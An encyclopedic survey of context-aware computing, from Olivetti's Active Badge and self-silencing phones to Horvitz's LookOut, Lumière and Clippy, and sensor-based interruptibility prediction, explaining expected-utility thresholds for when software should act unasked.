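# Acting on User Intent Inferred from Sensors: The Record of Context-Aware Computing

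## From sensor reading to automatic action

Context-aware computing is the branch of computer science that deals with systems that sense a person's situation and adjust their behavior to it without waiting for a command. Examples include a thermostat that turns the heating down when the house empties and a watch that calls an ambulance after its wearer has a hard fall. "Context" means the information about a person's situation, such as place, company or activity, that the system uses to decide what to do. The field is about thirty-five years old, and it has always had difficulty using readings of sound, movement and position to work out what people want a system to do.

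### Badges, rooms and telephone calls

The idea took shape around 1990 at two industrial laboratories. At Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), Mark Weiser had coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988 for a future in which hundreds of small computers in every room would replace the personal computer and go unnoticed. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he argued that a computer could adapt in useful ways given only the room it was in, "without requiring even a hint of artificial intelligence". One example was a diary that writes itself. It would record several people spending time in the same room as a meeting, whose subject was most probably whatever files were open on the room's display. Such an entry is a guess, because the diary would also record three people waiting for a repairman as a meeting.

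The other laboratory was Olivetti Research Ltd (ORL) in Cambridge, England, which built the system that most histories of the field start from. In *The Active Badge Location System*, Want, Hopper and colleagues (1992) described a 40-gram badge that clipped to a shirt and sent out its own infrared code for a tenth of a second every 15 seconds. Infrared light does not pass through walls, so the sensor that picked up the code showed which room the wearer was in. Software turned the sightings into a table on the receptionist's screen, listing each person's name, location, nearest telephone extension and the percentage likelihood that they were still there. The receptionist used the table to put incoming calls through by hand.

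Management asked all 32 staff to wear badges for two weeks and made wearing them optional after that. Want and colleagues report that far fewer calls were misdirected and that people kept wearing the badges, but they give no counts, and the staff worked at the laboratory that invented the badge, so they were likely to favor it. The system later spread to the Cambridge University Computer Laboratory, which had more than 200 badges and 300 sensors in daily use.

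At ORL a human forwarded the calls, although later accounts, including Abowd and Mynatt's *Charting Past, Present, and Future Research in Ubiquitous Computing*, associate the badge with automatic call forwarding. The group took automatic routing only as far as a proof of concept, partly because British telephone companies showed little interest in adapting their exchanges. The staff next asked for more control over when calls followed them. Want and colleagues noted that most people would rather not take an unexpected call when their boss has just called them in, so a call can be unwelcome even when the badge has the location exactly right.

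In *Context-Aware Computing Applications*, an early paper in the field, Schilit, Adams and Want (1994) at PARC classified applications by whether the system supplies information or carries out a command, and by whether the user or the system initiates this. A print command that goes to the nearest printer by default still waits for the user. They called commands that run automatically context-triggered actions and wrote them as IF-THEN rules. One rule was meant to play a rooster's crow whenever anyone made coffee. It ran when a badge attached to the office coffee maker "arrived" in the kitchen, an event the programmer took to mean that someone was making coffee. Schilit and colleagues also warned that automatic changes may confuse people, particularly when the system has the context wrong or when users do not know which parts of their situation it takes into account.

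The lasting definition of context comes from Dey and Abowd's *Towards a Better Understanding of Context and Context-Awareness*. They define it as any information that helps describe the situation of a person, place or thing, as long as it matters to the interaction between the user and the application. This excludes very little. Their later remark that an application's designer, rather than the application, works out why a situation is occurring is more useful here. The designer of an electronic tour guide, for example, has decided in advance that a visitor who walks up to a site is interested in it, so a visitor who is only sheltering from the rain gets the commentary too. Abowd, Dey and colleagues had built such a guide, described in *Context-awareness in wearable and ubiquitous computing* (1997). They came to think that pursuing ever finer positioning was a mistake, because knowing which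 way a visitor was facing would help more in predicting what the visitor was attending to.

### A phone that silences itself in a meeting

A team at Carnegie Mellon University built a phone of this kind. *SenSay* (Siewiorek, Smailagic and colleagues, 2003) describes the first version, and *Context-Aware Mobile Computing* (Krause, Smailagic and Siewiorek, 2006) describes a later one. There are several steps between the microphone and the ringer, and each relies on an assumption that the previous step did not.

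The phone starts with raw signals from microphones and accelerometers (sensors that register movement and tilt) worn on the body. To use these signals, the designers have to assume that the sensors are in the right place and on the right person. Want and colleagues acknowledged the equivalent problem at ORL. Their system "tracks badges and NOT people", so anyone who left a badge on a desk appeared to the receptionist to be there.

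Thousands of sound samples a second are too many to write sensible rules about, so software reduces them to features, a few numbers that summarise a stretch of signal. In the later SenSay, these included a running average of loudness and the frequency spectrum of eight seconds of arm movement, which clearly shows regular motion such as walking. The 2003 version also looked back over as much as ten minutes of data to keep the phone from flipping between settings. Designers who use features assume that the summary keeps the difference that matters and covers the right length of time. Smoothing keeps the phone's settings stable, but it can also delay the change when a meeting starts.

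The next step is to identify the user's activity. When the phone detected frequent speech, background noise at the level of conversation and little movement, it entered a state that the designers considered typical of meetings. Dinner with a friend fits that description just as well, and someone who listens to a presentation for an hour without speaking may not fit it at all. Even much simpler distinctions were difficult to make. Krause and colleagues had eleven people sit, walk, run and talk, and looked for cut-off values that would separate low, medium and high activity in everyone. They found values that worked for most people, but one person's cut-off between medium and high could conflict with another's between low and medium.

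The designers called the meeting-like state "Uninterruptible", a name that assumes the user's intent, meaning what they want done at that moment. Talking in a meeting is only an activity, and a microphone cannot detect whether the person talking wants the phone to ring. The designers inferred that the person does not, based only on their general belief about people in meetings.

The 2003 version of the phone then turned the ringer off, answered every call with a text message, and vibrated only when the light level was low (presumably because the phone was then in a pocket or bag). Even a correct guess about intent does not show which of these actions the user wants. Someone who wants quiet might still want to feel the phone buzz, or might not want every caller told that they are busy. The team allowed for emergencies by letting callers get through if they rang again within three minutes.

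Dey conceded the general point years later in *Context-Awareness in the Virtual and Real World*. Context-aware systems try to infer what people intend but at best approximate it, Dey wrote, and the approximation causes "all sorts of usability problems".

### Activity, intent and preference

Khalil and Connelly (2005), in *Improving Cell Phone Awareness by Using Calendar Information*, measured how loose the link is between being in a meeting and wanting silence. They took the phone owner's activity from a calendar instead of sensors. Ten students at Indiana University each carried a handheld computer that simulated phone calls at random times over five working days, for a total of 340 calls. After each call, the device prompted the student to report whether the alert had been suitable, which setting would have been better if not, and what they were doing.

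For meetings, the students gave 23 answers of Quiet (vibrate), 6 of Off, 25 of Normal and 2 of Loud. A phone that detected every meeting perfectly and always went quiet or switched off would therefore have matched 29 of the 56 answers. The true mismatch is probably somewhat smaller, because "Normal" meant whatever default the owner had chosen, and at least one student's default was the same as Quiet. For classes, 47 of the 48 answers were Quiet or Off. How well a designer can predict what people want from their activity therefore depends heavily on the activity.

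Khalil and Connelly found that individual students were more consistent than the group, with a predictable setting for 89% of any one student's activities. Such a regularity is a preference, something a person favours across situations, and it can differ from what that person intends on a given afternoon. A manager may prefer a silent phone in all meetings but be waiting this Tuesday for a call from her daughter's school. Her activity and preference are the same as last Tuesday, but her intent has changed, and neither her calendar nor her microphone shows the change.

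Krause and colleagues gave up on fixed rules for a similar reason. They interviewed ten students, who each thought between four and nine situations were worth telling apart and disagreed about what the phone should do in them. The later SenSay therefore learned from its owner's ringer changes, storing each one as an example of what that person wanted in that context. This replaces the designer's assumption about meetings with the assumption that what people do with their phones shows what they want. One of Khalil and Connelly's students liked automatic switching because they always forgot to turn the phone off in class. Software that learned from that student's ringer changes would have wrongly concluded that they were content for the phone to ring in lectures.

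### What a system can do with its guess

A system that has inferred a meeting can respond in several ways. It can display the inference and let a person decide what to do, as the badge system did for the receptionist. It can make a suggestion, such as silencing the phone until three, and act only if the user accepts. It can ask for the fact it lacks, such as whether the meeting has started, instead of guessing. Or it can act automatically and rely on the user to override it, that is, to reverse or correct the action afterwards.

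Asking users what they want, suggesting actions and acting automatically all have drawbacks for the user. Lieberman and Selker, in *Out of Context* (2000), observed that a software agent can learn what its user intends only by asking or by inferring it from context. Asking about everything soon exhausts people, and a wrong inference is very noticeable and annoying. Their example was the Microsoft Word feature that capitalises the first word of a sentence. It could mistake the full stop of an abbreviation for the end of a sentence, capitalise the next word, and restore the capital after the user undid it. Abowd and colleagues built a desktop program that suggested actions for any text the user selected, and saw that the list could quickly become overwhelming. How sure a system should be before it acts unasked depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

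### Counting the mistakes

Suppose that the owner of a self-silencing phone gets 200 calls in a month, 20 of them during meetings. These invented counts show how the phone might do:

| | Owner in a meeting | Owner not in a meeting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone infers a meeting | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| Phone infers no meeting | 4 | 162 | 166 |
| Total | 20 | 180 | 200 |

The 18 calls in the top row are false positives: the phone inferred a meeting when there was none, and the owner may have missed the call. The 4 below the 16 are false negatives, calls that rang during a real meeting. The base rate is how often the event occurs overall, here 20 in 200 calls, or 10%. Precision is the share of the phone's detections that are correct, here 16 out of 34, or 47%. So when this phone goes silent, it is wrong more often than right, even though it silences 16 of the 20 meeting calls and only one in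 ten of the others.

Precision is low because of the base rate. If the same phone belonged to someone who received half of their calls in meetings, then out of 200 calls it would correctly silence 80 of the 100 that came during meetings and wrongly silence 10 of the other 100, for a precision of 89%. For events rarer than meetings, such as car crashes, precision falls much further.

None of this shows in the overall accuracy. The phone in the table classifies 178 of 200 calls correctly, or 89%. A phone with no sensors that never inferred a meeting would score 90%.

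Researchers mostly get figures like these from recorded data. People wear the sensors and note down what they are doing, and the researchers compare the software's guesses with the notes. A high score shows that the software can name the activity, but not that anyone would be better off if the phone acted on it. The notes seldom record what people wanted, and a ring in a meeting and a missed call from a hospital count equally as errors. Recordings also leave out how people adapt. ORL's receptionist came to depend on the badge display within a month. An owner who trusts the phone in the same way will stop silencing it by hand, so it will ring whenever the software fails to detect a meeting. Abowd and Mynatt add, from research on speech and handwriting recognition, that people's satisfaction also depends on how complicated it is to recover from an error and how much they gain for their effort.

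An automatic action can also suit the user when the inference behind it is wrong. In Khalil and Connelly's trial, the calendar was right about only 62% of the students' activities, yet the students rated the alert as appropriate for 87% of the calls they evaluated, and all of them said they would use such a phone. They had chosen the setting for each activity themselves, and mistaking homework for television does no harm if the student wants the same ringer for both. But the calls were simulated, and the students were told to think of the callers as anonymous. Most did not mind missing the calls, but Khalil and Connelly doubted that this would hold for real ones.

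## LookOut and the Office Assistant: software that estimated when help was wanted

If someone can put numbers on the good and the harm that a system might do by acting unasked, they can calculate exactly how sure it should be before it acts. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out the rule for LookOut, a scheduling program that used the text of an email as evidence instead of a signal from a badge. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes both the program and the rule. "Mixed-initiative" means that either the person or the software may act first.

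LookOut ran on top of Outlook, Microsoft's email and calendar program. When the user opened a message, a classifier (software that sorts items into categories) used the header, subject and body to estimate the probability that the user would want to see the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz first trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. It then learned from the user's behavior. If the user opened the calendar within a set time of reading a message, LookOut stored that message as relevant.

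LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead, depending on the estimated probability that the user wanted help. When it went ahead, it searched the email for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct and save. It calculated relative dates from the day the message was written, so "tomorrow" in yesterday's email became today. In one mode, an animated character asked the questions aloud, and the user could answer "sure" or "go away". If the user didn't answer, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

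### The action threshold

Leave asking aside for a moment. The user either has the goal of scheduling something or does not, and the software either acts or does not, which makes four outcomes. Give each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. If $p$ is the probability that the user has the goal, the expected utility of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

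$$EU(\text{act}) = p\,u(\text{act, goal}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{act, no goal})$$

$$EU(\text{no act}) = p\,u(\text{no act, goal}) + (1-p)\,u(\text{no act, no goal})$$

The software should act when the expected utility of acting is the larger of the two. To find the point where they are equal, set one equal to the other and collect the terms:

$$p\,[u(\text{act, goal}) - u(\text{no act, goal})] = (1-p)\,[u(\text{no act, no goal}) - u(\text{act, no goal})]$$

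The bracket on the left is what the user gains from a wanted action, and the bracket on the right is what the user loses from an unwanted one. Solving for $p$ gives the action threshold:

$$p^* = \frac{u(\text{no act, no goal}) - u(\text{act, no goal})}{[u(\text{no act, no goal}) - u(\text{act, no goal})] + [u(\text{act, goal}) - u(\text{no act, goal})]}$$

So the threshold is the loss from an unwanted action divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a wanted one. It is 0.5 when the loss and gain are equal, and 0.9 when the loss is nine times the gain.

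These invented utilities show how much depends on the price of a mistake:

| | User wants to schedule | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act, if a mistake is cheap | 1 | 0.6 |
| Act, if a mistake is costly | 1 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Ask first | 0.8 | 0.7 |

A mistake does little harm if the software only opens a calendar window that the user can close with a click. A wanted action then gains 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 and an unwanted one loses 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, so the threshold is 0.3/(0.6 + 0.3), or 0.33. The software should open the calendar even when it is nearly twice as likely to be wrong as right. A mistake would do more harm if the software sent invitations to everyone named in the message. The loss would then rise to 0.9, and the threshold to 0.9/(0.6 + 0.9), or 0.6.

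Asking has its own two utilities. Horvitz expects asking to be worth less than acting if the user has the goal, and more than acting if the user does not. With the figures in the table, asking becomes better than doing nothing at a probability of 0.2/(0.2 + 0.4), or 0.33. When a mistake is serious, acting becomes better than asking only at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.2), or 0.78. The software should then do nothing below 0.33, ask between 0.33 and 0.78, and act above that. At 0.7 it should ask, although it would have acted if it had no way to ask.

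When acting on a wrong guess does little harm, the same question is never worth asking. Asking lowers the value of the outcome to the user by 0.2 whatever the answer is (from 1 to 0.8, or from 0.9 to 0.7), and knowing the answer never raises it by more than 0.2. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply this comparison to language-model agents, weighing the expected gain from an answer against the effort of giving it. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, their method matched or beat the best alternatives they had tuned by hand.

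### Cheap errors, easy dismissal and doing less

Horvitz also lists twelve design principles, several of which change the values in the formula. One is to limit the harm done by poor guesses. LookOut's offers timed out by themselves, and users could decline one by simply closing the message. An unwanted offer therefore did less harm, which lowered the threshold for making one.

Another is to let people start and stop the service directly. LookOut kept an icon on the screen so that users could call it up when it had not offered help. Doing nothing is then less bad for a user who wants to schedule something, so the threshold rises and the software has less reason to interrupt. If the icon raises the utility of doing nothing for that user from 0.4 to 0.8, the threshold when a mistake would do little harm goes from 0.33 to 0.6.

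Horvitz also recommends that software do less when it is unsure, but do it correctly. If LookOut could not find a particular day and time in the message, it showed the most likely week and left the rest to the user. Even when it guessed wrong, the user usually ended up near the right place in the calendar.

Users could set the utilities or just the two thresholds for asking and acting. They could also run LookOut by hand and have it show a red check mark whenever it would have acted, which let them judge its guesses before relying on them. Horvitz reports no figures for how often those guesses were right and no trial of the rule against a simpler one, which leaves the mathematics and one working program as the case for the rule.

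### Lumière: guessing who needs help with a spreadsheet

Horvitz had already worked on the problem in Lumière, a Microsoft project that began in 1993 and tried to tell when people using the Excel spreadsheet program needed help. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a test of whether human experts could do this. In what is known as a Wizard of Oz study, the researchers gave volunteers tasks in Excel and told them that an experimental help system was tracking their work. The advice actually came from Excel experts in another room, who could see the volunteers' screens but did not know what the tasks were.

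The experts could recognise what people were trying to do, but only with difficulty, and they were usually unsure. Bad advice was harmful because volunteers took it seriously and started trying the features it mentioned. The experts then thought they had guessed right and sent more advice along the same lines. With practice, the experts grew more cautious and began their messages with "if you are trying to do x". Software that learns from what people do after it advises them can go wrong in the same way, since following a suggestion is weak evidence that someone wanted it.

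The Lumière prototype estimated from mouse and keyboard activity whether a user would welcome help. It combined single events into patterns such as "menu surfing" and fed these to a Bayesian network, a model of how the probability of one thing depends on others. Users who would welcome help are more likely to pause after a burst of activity, but so are users distracted by something unrelated. A pause is therefore stronger evidence that help is wanted if the user has also just searched through several menus. Recent actions counted for more than old ones. The network covered about 40 problems people have with Excel and took account of the user's skill.

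The prototype estimated both what the user needed help with and how likely the user was to want help at that moment. It offered help only when that likelihood passed a threshold, which the user could adjust with a slider. In one example, a small window of suggestions appeared after a user searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology, and the offer did not return until the most likely help topics had changed. The team also experimented with setting the threshold by weighing the benefits and drawbacks of offering help, as LookOut later did.

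### What Microsoft shipped

In January 1997 Microsoft released a descendant of Lumière as the Office Assistant. It was an animated character, by default a paper clip that people came to call Clippy. *A Light-Hearted Interlude with Clippy*, a post from SIGCIS, a society of computing historians, notes that the share of households with a PC rose from 23% to 37% between 1993 and 1997, and that many of the new owners needed help.

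According to Horvitz and colleagues, the Assistant could reason about thousands of goals in each Office program, but it kept no record of the user's skill, looked at only the last few actions, and did not combine those actions with the words of a typed question. Microsoft also dropped the estimate of whether the user wanted help, and the Bayesian part of the Assistant gave suggestions only when someone asked for them. In Microsoft's *More about learning from the past*, Steven Sinofsky, who led the Office 97 design team, says that a user who clicked Print, cancelled, clicked Print again and then clicked on the character would get help with printing.

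A different mechanism made the character appear unasked. In a later web page, *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz calls it a "relatively simple rule-based system" that the Office team had put on top of the Bayesian one. The researchers had worried when they heard of the plan that the system would distract people. The periodic tips did not depend on what the user was doing. Salon interviewed Horvitz for *Tough Room for the 'Toons* (1997), which described the tips as essentially random.

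The most notorious rule applied when someone started a new document in Word, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. The Assistant then displayed a message saying that they seemed to be writing a letter and offering to help. Sinofsky calls this "really *the* mistake" in chapter 42 of the online memoir *Hardcore Software*. Anyone who accepted got a very complicated set of options, most of which went unused.

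The letter rule must have been right nearly every time about what the user was doing. But Horvitz's formula depends on the probability that the user wanted help with the letter, which the rule did not estimate. The formula would also have set a high threshold for offering help, because even people who wanted it gained little from what they got.

Clifford Nass, a Stanford professor whom Microsoft consulted about the character, recalls that it also kept offering help with letters no matter how many times the user had refused. In *How I Made Clippy Lovable*, he adds that fixing this would have taken advanced artificial intelligence. That seems too generous, since a simple formula could have taken refusals into account. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for estimating a chance from a short record, puts the chance that the next offer will be welcome at (acceptances + 1)/(offers + 2).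 After two refusals that is one in four, already below the threshold for a minor mistake in the example above, and after ten it is one in twelve.

### Why people disliked it

Users soon complained about the Assistant, and by May 1997 Salon was quoting some who found it "obnoxious" and "pesky". Sinofsky replied that newsgroup posts were a poor sample and that feedback had been overwhelmingly positive. According to *Hardcore Software*, the Assistant had also received more praise in early testing than most people would now believe. That is plausible, since people meeting the character for the first time in a laboratory had not yet had to refuse its repeated offers to help with letters.

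Chris Pratley, another Microsoft manager, later estimated that about half of users loved the Assistant and half hated it. In a passage that Kennedy (2004) quotes in *clippy and user experience*, Pratley says Microsoft turned the Assistant off by default in Office XP because 50% was not good enough when much of the other half felt so strongly. Microsoft (2001) said at the time that it was because Office XP was so easy to use that nobody needed Clippy any more. Pratley's account is easier to believe, although he gives no survey figures. Microsoft retired the character altogether in 2007.

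People who worked on the Assistant still disagree about what went wrong. Horvitz thinks Microsoft left out the part meant to determine when to interrupt. Sinofsky was hurt to read a version of this in *The Economist*. He answers in *Hardcore Software* that the artificial intelligence was inadequate because Office had too many commands and too many decisions to make at any one time.

Horvitz and colleagues stated in their 1998 paper, while the Assistant was still on sale, that the product did not use the probability that a user wanted help to trigger its offers. Clippy's failure is therefore poor evidence against software that does. The paper reports no trial of the Lumière trigger with ordinary Office users, so it does not show whether they would have liked it. Sinofsky's objection also has some force, because going from 40 problems to thousands makes each one rarer, and a smaller share of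 the software's detections would then be correct.

Luke Swartz, then a student at Stanford, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment for a thesis on why people hated the paper clip. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz blamed both the concept and the implementation, and above all the unrequested offer to help with a letter, but also found some users who thought the Assistant helpful. *About why people hate Clippy* (Nova, 2009) quotes his findings that beginners, whom the Assistant was supposed to help most, were unsure what it was for, and that fairly experienced users thought it was responsible for other things Word did unprompted, such as automatic formatting. Some of the anger at Clippy may have been about the kind of stubborn autocorrection that Lieberman and Selker complained of.

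An experiment at Georgia Tech provides the best evidence on whether people object to unrequested help in itself or only to bad help. In *Be Quiet?*, Xiao, Catrambone and Stasko had 49 students edit a document in an unfamiliar text editor. Some had a printed manual, some had an on-screen assistant that answered spoken questions, and some had an assistant that also volunteered suggestions. A hidden experimenter controlled both assistants and never volunteered the same command twice.

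Of the 15 students who got unasked suggestions, 12 liked them, although the students had decidedly negative opinions of Clippy. But the suggestions did not measurably help. Students took an average of 874 seconds with them, 869 with the assistant that only answered questions and 805 with the manual, differences that chance could easily produce. The students were working through a fixed list of changes, so the experimenter had a very good idea of what they would need next. Their approval therefore applies to help that is almost always right, and does not show how people would react to an assistant that was right half the time.

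Nass thought Clippy's problem was social. A modified version asked whether its help had been useful and, if the user said no, angrily criticized Microsoft and opened a complaint email for the user to send. By Nass's account, all 25 people who saw this version loved it, though its guesses were no better than before. This is closer to an anecdote than an experiment, since Nass describes no comparison group and the joke was new to everyone. Still, it suggests that people's reactions to an assistant can change a lot without any improvement in its accuracy.

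### What the rule needs to know

A threshold is of little use unless the probabilities compared with it are calibrated, meaning that the user wants to schedule something for about 80% of the messages to which the classifier assigns a probability of 80%. LookOut's first training set made this difficult because half its messages were relevant to the calendar, which is true of few people's inboxes.

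Suppose that only one message in ten in the real inbox is relevant. If half the messages in the training set were relevant, an estimate of 80% means the words in the message multiply the odds by four, from 1:1 to 4:1. In the real inbox, the same words raise the odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. When a mistake would be serious, LookOut would go ahead at 80%, but at 31% it should not even ask. Software can correct for the difference if it has the true proportion of relevant messages, and LookOut's continued training on its owner's mail would have helped.

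The classifier was also trained to predict slightly the wrong thing. LookOut counted a message as relevant if the user opened the calendar soon afterwards, but a user who opens the calendar doesn't necessarily want software to open it. Whether they want that help may depend on things that aren't in the email, such as a private reason for avoiding the sender.

The utilities are even harder to estimate, because they change from moment to moment. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse for someone deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that inaction is worse for someone in a hurry, which lowers it. If hurry cuts the value of inaction from 0.4 to 0.1 for a user who wants to schedule something, the threshold for a minor mistake drops from 0.33 to 0.25. The software then has to estimate concentration and hurry as well as the goal, and it can get any of them wrong. LookOut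 addressed a small part of this problem by waiting longer to offer help when a message was long, because Horvitz had found that people spent more time on long messages before turning to the calendar.

Utilities also differ between people. In *Who's Asking For Help?*, Hui and Boutilier (2006) treat the software as uncertain about both what a user needs and how the user prefers to interact. Asking people in advance may not resolve that uncertainty. In the Georgia Tech experiment, only four of the 18 students whose assistant just answered questions liked the idea of unasked suggestions, but most of the students who received suggestions were pleased with them. Xiao and colleagues suspect that memories of Clippy had put off the other 14. An advantage of a slider like Lumière's is that people can move it after trying the help. The fixed utilities for asking also leave out anything the software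 could learn from the user's answer beyond yes or no.

The formula applies to a limited range of cases, even when its inputs are exactly right. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls the work on mixed-initiative interaction the sharpest early statement of when software should step in, but notes that it covers only a single candidate service or notification within a bounded interaction. An assistant that could do a thousand different things would need probabilities and utilities for all of them.

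The formula also treats acting without permission as one more loss to weigh against the gains. If the gain from a wanted action is large enough compared with the loss from an unwanted one, the threshold falls towards zero and the software should act even when the user is very unlikely to want the action. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which extends Horvitz's rule to language-model agents and adds a penalty for lost privacy, rejects this reasoning for actions that need the user's authorization. It holds that no expected benefit can make up for a lack of authorization.

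## Predicting whether a person can be interrupted

Horvitz's rule needs an estimate of how much harm an unwanted interruption would do, and that harm changes through the day. In the early 2000s, several research groups tried to use sensors to estimate a person's interruptibility, meaning how acceptable an interruption would be at a given moment. They checked their estimates by asking people at random times how interruptible they were.

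### Four offices and 602 hours of recordings

For *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors* (2003), Hudson, Fogarty and colleagues put a camera and a microphone in each of the offices of four senior administrators at Carnegie Mellon University. They recorded each office for 14 to 22 working days, 602 hours in all. About twice an hour, at random times, they used a loudspeaker to prompt the administrator to rate how interruptible they were at that moment, from 1 (most) to 5 (least). The administrators were in the room for 672 of these prompts.

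The researchers did not yet know which sensors would be worth building, so they simulated them. Students watched the five minutes before each prompt and noted, for every 15 seconds, how many guests there were, whether the administrator was talking, typing, standing or on the phone, and other things a sensor could plausibly detect. The researchers then used machine learning to find patterns in these notes that separated ratings of 5 from all other ratings. They trained the software on 90% of the data, tested it on the other 10%, and did this ten times.

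The most accurate version of the software was right 78.1% of the time. Always predicting "interruptible" would have been right 68.0% of the time, because only 215 of the 672 ratings were 5s, which counted as not interruptible. The software correctly classified 118 of those 215 moments and missed 97. It also wrongly classified 50 of the other 457 moments as not interruptible.

Hudson and colleagues thought most users would mind an unwanted interruption more than a needless delay, so they also built a more cautious version. They report that it avoided unwanted interruptions in 90% of its predictions, but software that always interrupted would score 68% on the same measure. The cautious version still missed 70 of the 215 bad moments, and it held messages back at 99 acceptable moments, compared with 50 for the original version.

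The 215 bad moments include 54 when the administrator heard the prompt but did not answer, usually because they were on the phone or had a guest. The researchers counted these as 5s, so part of the link between talking and being busy in the data comes from that scoring choice. Hudson and colleagues found that leaving the 54 cases out barely changed the accuracy.

### How well people did with the same recordings

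An accuracy of 78% is hard to judge without knowing how well a person would do. Fogarty, Hudson and colleagues (2005) tested this in a longer article, also called *Predicting Human Interruptibility with Sensors*. They showed clips from the offices to 40 people, most of them students. Each person watched the 15 or 30 seconds before each of 60 prompts, imagined having just walked in and deciding whether to interrupt, and guessed the rating.

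On the full five-point scale, the observers chose the right number 30.7% of the time, only slightly better than the 29.4% they would have scored by always answering 5. On the simpler task of telling 5s from lower ratings, they scored 76.9%, against 70.6% for always guessing "interruptible". The base rate differs slightly from the software's because the researchers left out some clips, such as sensitive ones. Longer clips did not help, and the most confident observers were no more accurate than the rest.

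In half of the 2,400 guesses, the observers thought the administrator was more interruptible than the administrator had said. They thought the administrator was less interruptible in only 19%. Fogarty and colleagues suspect that self-interest is the cause, since people who want to interrupt someone may tend to see that person as free.

With more features to choose from, the software's best score rose to 82.4%, significantly better than the observers'. But the comparison favors the software, because it had learned from hundreds of ratings by these same four administrators, while the observers did not recognize the people they saw. An assistant who had worked outside one of these offices for years might well have scored higher than both. The researchers also included ratings from all four people in both the training and test data, so the score does not show how well the software would do with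 a fifth person.

### Is anyone talking?

Most of the software's accuracy came from data on whether anyone in the room was talking. The 30 most informative single measures all concerned talking or the telephone. Talking accompanies many other things that make an interruption unwelcome, such as having a visitor or being on a call. Fogarty and colleagues suggest that phone calls are especially bad times to interrupt because the person on the other end cannot see someone waiting at the door and pause the conversation.

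| Who or what made the estimate | Accuracy | Always guessing "interruptible" |
|---|---|---|
| Human observers | 76.9% | 70.6% |
| Software given only whether anyone was talking | 75.9% | 68.0% |
| Software given talking, phone, keyboard, mouse and time of day | 79.2% | 68.0% |
| The same, with talking detected by a real microphone | 76.9% | 68.0% |
| Software given every simulated sensor | 82.4% | 68.0% |

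The real microphone stood next to the recording computer's fan, and the software that processed its sound had only 80% agreement with the students' judgments of whether anyone was talking. The overall estimate still matched the human observers.

Fogarty, Hudson and Lai used real sensors instead of simulated ones in *Examining the Robustness of Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility* (2004). They fitted the offices of ten employees of a corporate research laboratory with microphones, motion detectors, and switches on the door and the telephone, and logged what each person did on the computer. Software trained on 975 interruptibility ratings distinguished the 5s (least interruptible) from lower ratings with 79.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for always guessing "interruptible".

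If a notification had arrived at each of the 975 moments, an ordinary computer would have delivered all of them, including 292 (30%) at moments the employee had rated 5. The software would have held back 178 notifications, 43 of them unnecessarily, and delivered 797, of which 157 (20%) would still have arrived at moments rated 5. The share of deliveries that were unwelcome would have fallen by a third, but the software would have missed more than half of the bad moments.

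The useful signals depended on the job. For the two managers, being on the phone was the best sign that they were busy, and a model trained only on their ratings was 87.7% accurate. The five researchers spent much of their time programming. They were less interruptible when using the mouse in their programming software but more interruptible when typing a lot, so overall computer activity would have been a misleading signal. The three interns shared offices, where the voices were often from other people's conversations. Their model was based on whether talk had taken up half of the previous half hour, and it detected only 27 of the 73 bad times to interrupt them.

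Detecting speech also doesn't help with someone who is concentrating in silence. In *Examining Task Engagement in Sensor-Based Statistical Models of Human Interruptibility*, Fogarty, Ko and colleagues acknowledged that earlier results had mainly been about social engagement, and turned to how absorbed people were in their work. The laboratory study may also have missed some moments when people were too absorbed to answer a prompt. If someone did not answer and was not on the phone, the researchers discarded the prompt because they could not tell whether anyone was there. One intern found the prompts so annoying that she asked the researchers to remove the sensors.

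### Waiting for a breakpoint

A system can also look for a gap in what someone is doing, rather than estimate how busy they are in general. Psychologists have found that people who watch someone wash dishes or fold clothes largely agree on the boundaries between actions, called breakpoints. Shamsi Iqbal and Brian Bailey at the University of Illinois thought notifications would do less harm at breakpoints, because people have less to keep in mind between actions than in the middle of one.

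Iqbal and Bailey first had to measure the harm interruptions cause. In earlier experiments, they had used an eye tracker to record people's pupils, which widen with mental effort, during short computer tasks. This showed which boundaries between steps came with the least effort and which with the most. In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Mental Workload as a Predictor of Opportune Moments* (2005), they interrupted 12 people at these points or at random. The interruption was a news article that covered the work area, and the person had to choose a title for it before carrying on. In a document-editing task, the best moment was after the last edit and before saving. The worst was after the person had placed the cursor and before they typed the change.

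After interruptions at the best moments, people took an average of 2.1 seconds to return to the task, compared with 6.7 seconds after the worst moments and 5.7 after random ones. The best and worst moments were usually only a few seconds apart, so a short wait could save most of the lost time. Annoyance ratings averaged 1.7 for the best moments, 2.1 for the worst and 2.4 for random ones, but the differences between the best moments and the others narrowly missed statistical significance. Without an interruption, the average was 1.3, significantly lower than for the best moments.

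In this experiment a person watched the screen and triggered each interruption by hand. *Oasis* (Iqbal and Bailey, 2010) describes software that finds the breakpoints itself. It classifies them as coarse (switching from programming to a media player), medium (moving from one code file to another) or fine (going from editing code to running it). An application that has a notification to deliver specifies which kind to wait for and the longest acceptable delay. Every few seconds, Oasis checks the last 30 seconds of mouse, keyboard and program activity for signs of a breakpoint. If no suitable one comes in time, the application delivers the message anyway.

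An application can also request the coarsest breakpoint within its time limit. Oasis then has to either release the message at the current breakpoint or wait for a coarser one. Suppose it detects a medium breakpoint with 50 seconds left. It checks its records for how long people took to get from a medium breakpoint to the next coarse one. If 30 of 100 such gaps lasted 50 seconds or less, it estimates a 30% chance of a coarse breakpoint in time. If this is below a preset threshold, it releases the message immediately.

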